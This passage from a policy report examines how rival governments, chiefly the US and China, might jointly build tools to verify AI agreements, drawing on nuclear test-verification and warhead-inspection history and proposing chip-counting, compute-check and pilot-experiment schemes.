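In the refusal test, for example, Kenya could lead the work on mobile-phone fraud, including the scoring rules. Its partners could give it a three-year grant for computing and a permanent right to reuse the tools. Kenya would start with open-weight models because no company could withdraw its access to them. None of this requires classified material or a large data centre, so security and cost would not be good reasons for a partner to decline.

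Most African countries couldn't support even that much alone. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union to pool experts from its member states. It would take time to negotiate, and the members would have to agree on who hosts and pays for it. Countries that share a language could begin sooner. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could jointly maintain Kiswahili questions and a Kiswahili grader, then offer both to the Network on terms they set.

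## Building inspection tools with a rival government

If allies doubt a shared tool, they can read its code, exchange engineers or rerun a test at home. The United States and China would allow each other very little of this, and each would suspect the other of wanting to cheat. They might still want a shared tool, because neither has much reason to keep a promise about AI if it can't tell whether the other is keeping it.

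Both governments have to trust a tool that checks whether one of them is keeping its promises. The inspecting country has to believe that the tool's results are genuine, and the country under inspection, the host, has to be confident that it reveals only what the two agreed to share. Arms-control specialists call the inspector's check authentication and the host's check certification, and each check makes the other harder. For example, inspectors would like to take the device apart after a measurement to look for tampering, but by then it may hold the host's secrets.

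No rival governments are known to have jointly built an inspection tool for AI. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on the same problem since the Cold War, with some success in measuring explosions and much less in inspecting warheads.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It took effect only in 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Seismometers abroad could detect every large test, but the size of the tremor depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the cooler rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet explosions look larger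 than they were.

The US government preferred to measure the explosion from close by. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return from the crushed end, which shows how far the wave has travelled at each moment. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same pattern stretched to twice the distance and twice the time, so it is possible to calculate the bomb's energy from the record.

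The two countries tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides also recorded the explosions on seismometers, so they could compare the two methods on the same bombs.

A cable that close can also pick up electrical signals from the first instants of the explosion, which might reveal how the bomb works. The two governments later agreed that the host could fit a device to block those signals. A companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions addressed the worry that inspectors might bring spying equipment. It required inspectors to supply two identical sets of their equipment, and the host chose which set they would use and kept the other to examine.

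In June 1990 the governments signed new rules for checking both treaties, which came into force that December. For tests above 50 kilotons, each side could choose to measure the other's explosion from close by. The experiment deserves some of the credit, because it showed that the method worked at both sites and that each country could host the other's weapons scientists. But better relations between the governments also helped, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already judged Soviet tests consistent with the treaty limit. The rules were of little use by the time they took effect, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October.

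### How an information barrier works

Warheads are harder to inspect than explosions, because a detector good enough to recognise a warhead may also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is meant to prevent that. It seals the detector and a small computer in a shielded box and shows the inspector only an answer in an agreed form, usually a red or green light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, developed this idea in their Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium removed from weapons programmes stayed out of them, even while its shape was still secret.

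The box needs two kinds of detector. The first measures gamma rays, whose energies show whether plutonium is present and what share of it is plutonium-240. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240. The second counts neutrons, which come mostly from plutonium-240 and show how much of it there is. If the neutron count indicates 120 grams and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the total, the object contains 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium. The computer compares that with an agreed minimum and turns on a green light if the object meets it. An object with twice as much plutonium would produce the same light, so the inspector doesn't learn the actual amount.

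The host also needs protection from the box, so engineers designed these boxes to cut their own power if anyone opened them and to keep no data afterwards. To check that a box had not been rigged, inspectors could study its plans and use it to measure unclassified samples, some of which should pass and some fail. But a rigged box might give correct results for the samples and then show green for every object the host declared to be a warhead.

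Random selection makes rigging risky. Suppose the host builds ten boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and three to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged all ten, the inspectors would be certain to find out. The host's best plan is to rig two, but even then there is only a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged box and take home three unrigged ones, and a 53% chance that they take home at least one rigged box. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise a rigged box when they dismantle one, which is much easier with simple electronics.

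Some designers have therefore turned to older technology. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a barrier built around a 1970s processor of the type used in the Apple II home computer. The processor's parts are large enough to examine, and nobody making the chip in the 1970s could have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later.

### Why nobody has used one in earnest

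American scientists demonstrated a barrier to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. A Russian weapons laboratory built another with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. The three partners had completed a model agreement for inspections, but neither the United States nor Russia brought such an agreement into force.

From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help to confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. Britain could not lawfully give Norway information about how to make a bomb, so the information barrier had to keep such details from Norwegian inspectors. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear power, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of the warhead's plutonium, and British staff played the inspectors. This let both sides make mistakes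 without revealing anything important.

The two countries designed a barrier together and showed that inspectors could follow an object through a secure building. They did not find a complete way for inspectors to authenticate a box after it had measured something secret, because the host would not let the box leave. A green light also shows only that an object contains the right sort of plutonium, not that it came from a real warhead, and better electronics couldn't fix this. The inspectors would need to know the object's history, perhaps by following it from a missile base.

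In both projects, building the detectors was easier than agreeing on what the equipment could reveal and who could touch it. Those negotiations took years, and the partners then had no disarmament agreement to use the equipment for. An AI project would run the same risk if engineers built a tool before their governments had decided which commitment it should verify.

### Explaining a weapon lock

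A government may also want its rival to have better safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in 1962. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the sharing was possible because both sides gained from preventing an unauthorised explosion and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

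Later locks were built deeper into the weapon, so explaining where to put one could mean discussing the bomb's design. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this difference in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that governments can share a simple safety technology by describing it, but that a complex one also requires practical knowledge, which scientists usually pass on by working together. That contact may expose secrets, so sharing a complex technology depends on whether the scientists already have a relationship that both governments trust.

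Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. In the 1990s, the United States worked closely with Russia on the security of Russian weapons. Scientists from the two countries' laboratories already knew one another by then, some of them from the 1988 experiment. The United States declined to give China advanced locks. It gave Pakistan other security help but not the locks, and Pakistanis reportedly feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

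Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of the politics of the time. Washington had urgent reasons to help Russia after the Soviet collapse, and it suspected China of stealing weapon designs in the 1990s. Still, the distinction is useful for AI. A government can tell a rival to run an agent's monitor on a separate computer without revealing anything about its own models. Teaching the rival to read transcripts or to get the best performance from a model would require prolonged contact between engineers and would reveal much more.

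### What inspection tools for AI would check

Any agreement on AI would need tools to check specific claims, such as how much computing power a company had used. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, asked for international work on such tools.

| Claim | How a tool could check it | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says | Serial numbers, inspections and timed signals | Usable in part, but no international register |
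| A data centre did no more than an agreed amount of computing | Chip counts, power readings and random checks of chips | Designs and early prototypes |
| A developer trained a model in the way it declared | Repeating random parts of the training | Research, mostly on small models |
| The model in use is the one that was tested | Digital fingerprints checked in an enclave | Small pilots |
| A model will always meet a safety rule | Mathematical proof | Far from ready for language models |

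Claims about a chip's location are probably the simplest to check. If a chip answers a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender, since nothing travels faster than light. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, and a country that extracted the key could answer from somewhere other than the chip's location. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit some sites.

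Counting chips also lets inspectors estimate the most computing a country could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. They would need about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a common threshold for the largest training runs. Inspectors who visited every month could rule out a run of that size at that site alone, without learning anything about the software.

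To catch smaller violations, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the inspector learns only whether the chip is in use. If a host had secretly diverted 5% of its chips, checking 60 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

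To let inspectors check the training itself, a developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and publish a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later pick an interval at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat that part of the training from the declared data. Like an information barrier, the computer would report only whether the result matched. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the tool has to allow small mismatches, and a dishonest developer might hide something within them. Repeating a declared run also would not reveal an undeclared one. To detect that, inspectors would have to account for how every large group of chips was used over time.

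None of these methods has yet supported an agreement between governments. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described computing checks as at an early stage and said they would need to withstand physical tampering. Mathematical proofs about a whole model's behaviour are further from use, and Bucknall and colleagues called them severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

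American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The first US-China session on AI took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards and agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Trump made clear that he didn't intend to share much technology. "When you're leading, you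 don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks could define serious risks and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a side failed to report one. The closest either government came to discussing evaluation tools was a remark by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

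The presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

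It isn't clear whether the promised working session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (udn), reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, but published sources up to early December don't describe the meeting. On 3 December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, in the Free Press Journal, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. As far as public sources show, the November exchange produced a spoken understanding and a promise of guardrails, but no shared test, definition or inspection tool.

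The human-control understanding would also be one of the hardest promises to check. A camera could show an officer pressing a button, but not whether the officer had considered the decision or just approved what the software recommended. An exchange of testing procedures would be a better start for joint technical work because it needs no access to the other side's systems. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident, as Gong Ke, a senior Chinese AI expert, urged at a forum in Hong Kong. Without a shared definition, each could honestly believe it had nothing to report.

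### Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with two jobs, like the IAEA's. It would help countries use AI peacefully and check that their governments were regulating the largest training runs properly. It could grow out of the Network and the AI summits, first running evaluations, then agreeing on safeguards, and later trying out audits and inspections of data centres.

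Countries would join partly to get chips, because under Belfield's companion agreement only countries with an approved system of regulation could import the most advanced ones. Each chip would have an identity number in a register, and inspectors would check chips at random to confirm that their declared owners still had them.

That incentive looks weaker for China than when Belfield wrote. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the best chips they could get under American licences, because China was trying to build its own. He also thought China was probably many years behind, and if so, access to better chips might still appeal to it. But the US tightened its chip restrictions again that month, and a country that expects to remain under restrictions has little reason to accept inspections in return for having them lifted.

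A more basic problem with the IAEA comparison is that an AI agency would have to inspect the strongest countries first, because they have most of the leading models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, requires full inspections only in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open, and the Trilateral Initiative failed to extend inspections to their former weapons material.

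It would also need a limit that continued to restrict the same AI abilities over time. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, a figure that changes slowly because it depends on physics. But the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. If it halved every year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years to have the same effect. The agency would then have to watch many more data centres.

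Rival governments are unlikely to create an agency with real powers soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A small technical office that maintained shared measurement tools would be more realistic, and a later treaty could use those tools.

### Espionage, backdoors and copies

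Both governments would worry that inspectors might spy. Someone counting chips in a data centre could also study its locks, cooling and network, and an engineer helping to design a monitoring device might learn how the host's chips work. Governments have managed this risk before by limiting what the equipment could record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist that the flight use one of the host's own aircraft.

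Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar limit for AI, using devices that don't depend on the details of a particular chip. An external power meter, for example, requires much less information about a chip than software running on it does. It also provides weaker evidence, since a chip may use similar amounts of power for training and for answering customers. Some espionage is probably unavoidable if inspectors enter the building, and a government confident of its lead may decide that the information gained from inspections isn't worth the exposure. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he would make that decision.

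Developing the device in the open would make a backdoor easier to find, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone found it. Each country could also build its own version from the same public design, and the two versions would be required to agree. If one showed green and the other red, the inspectors would know that something was wrong, though not who was responsible. This works best for simple devices. Neither country could realistically check every circuit of the other's most advanced AI chips, so a tool that runs on those chips would always require some trust in their maker.

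The most serious objection is that software is harder to track than warheads. Inspectors can count warheads, and a hidden one takes up space and needs scarce material. But someone can copy a trained model onto a few drives and carry it out of an inspected building in minutes, so destroying the original doesn't prove that no copies remain.

Belfield proposes counting chips instead. The largest training runs need huge data centres with enough electricity for a city, and many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each sensitive nuclear item on one international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Counting chips is a good way to check promises about training but a poor way to check promises about what happens afterwards, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken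 if developers could train leading models across many scattered sites or with much less computing.

The two governments should therefore choose promises they can check with the tools. They could reasonably hope to check that nobody had trained a model above an agreed size in any declared data centre. Intelligence agencies could keep looking for undeclared data centres, as they do for undeclared nuclear sites. The governments could not prove that a rival had deleted a model or that no secret copy existed.

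### Trying a tool before there is a treaty

A small version of the 1988 experiment would let both countries learn how well a device works before they had to rely on it. Each could offer a room that held 64 ordinary chips and an open-weight model, with nothing secret in it. Both would build a monitoring box to the same public design, perhaps one that reads only power use and network traffic. They would have to clear the design with their export-control authorities first.

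For a month, the host would run both declared and hidden training on the chips. The visiting team would use the box to estimate how much computing had taken place and on which days. The host would also give the model a random 20-digit number to remember and invite the visitors to recover it from anything the box recorded. The teams would then swap roles.

This would test both worries at once. The box would be no use for inspections if the visitors missed most of the hidden training, and it would reveal too much if they recovered the number. Either result would do little harm, because the model would be public and the secret would be a meaningless number.
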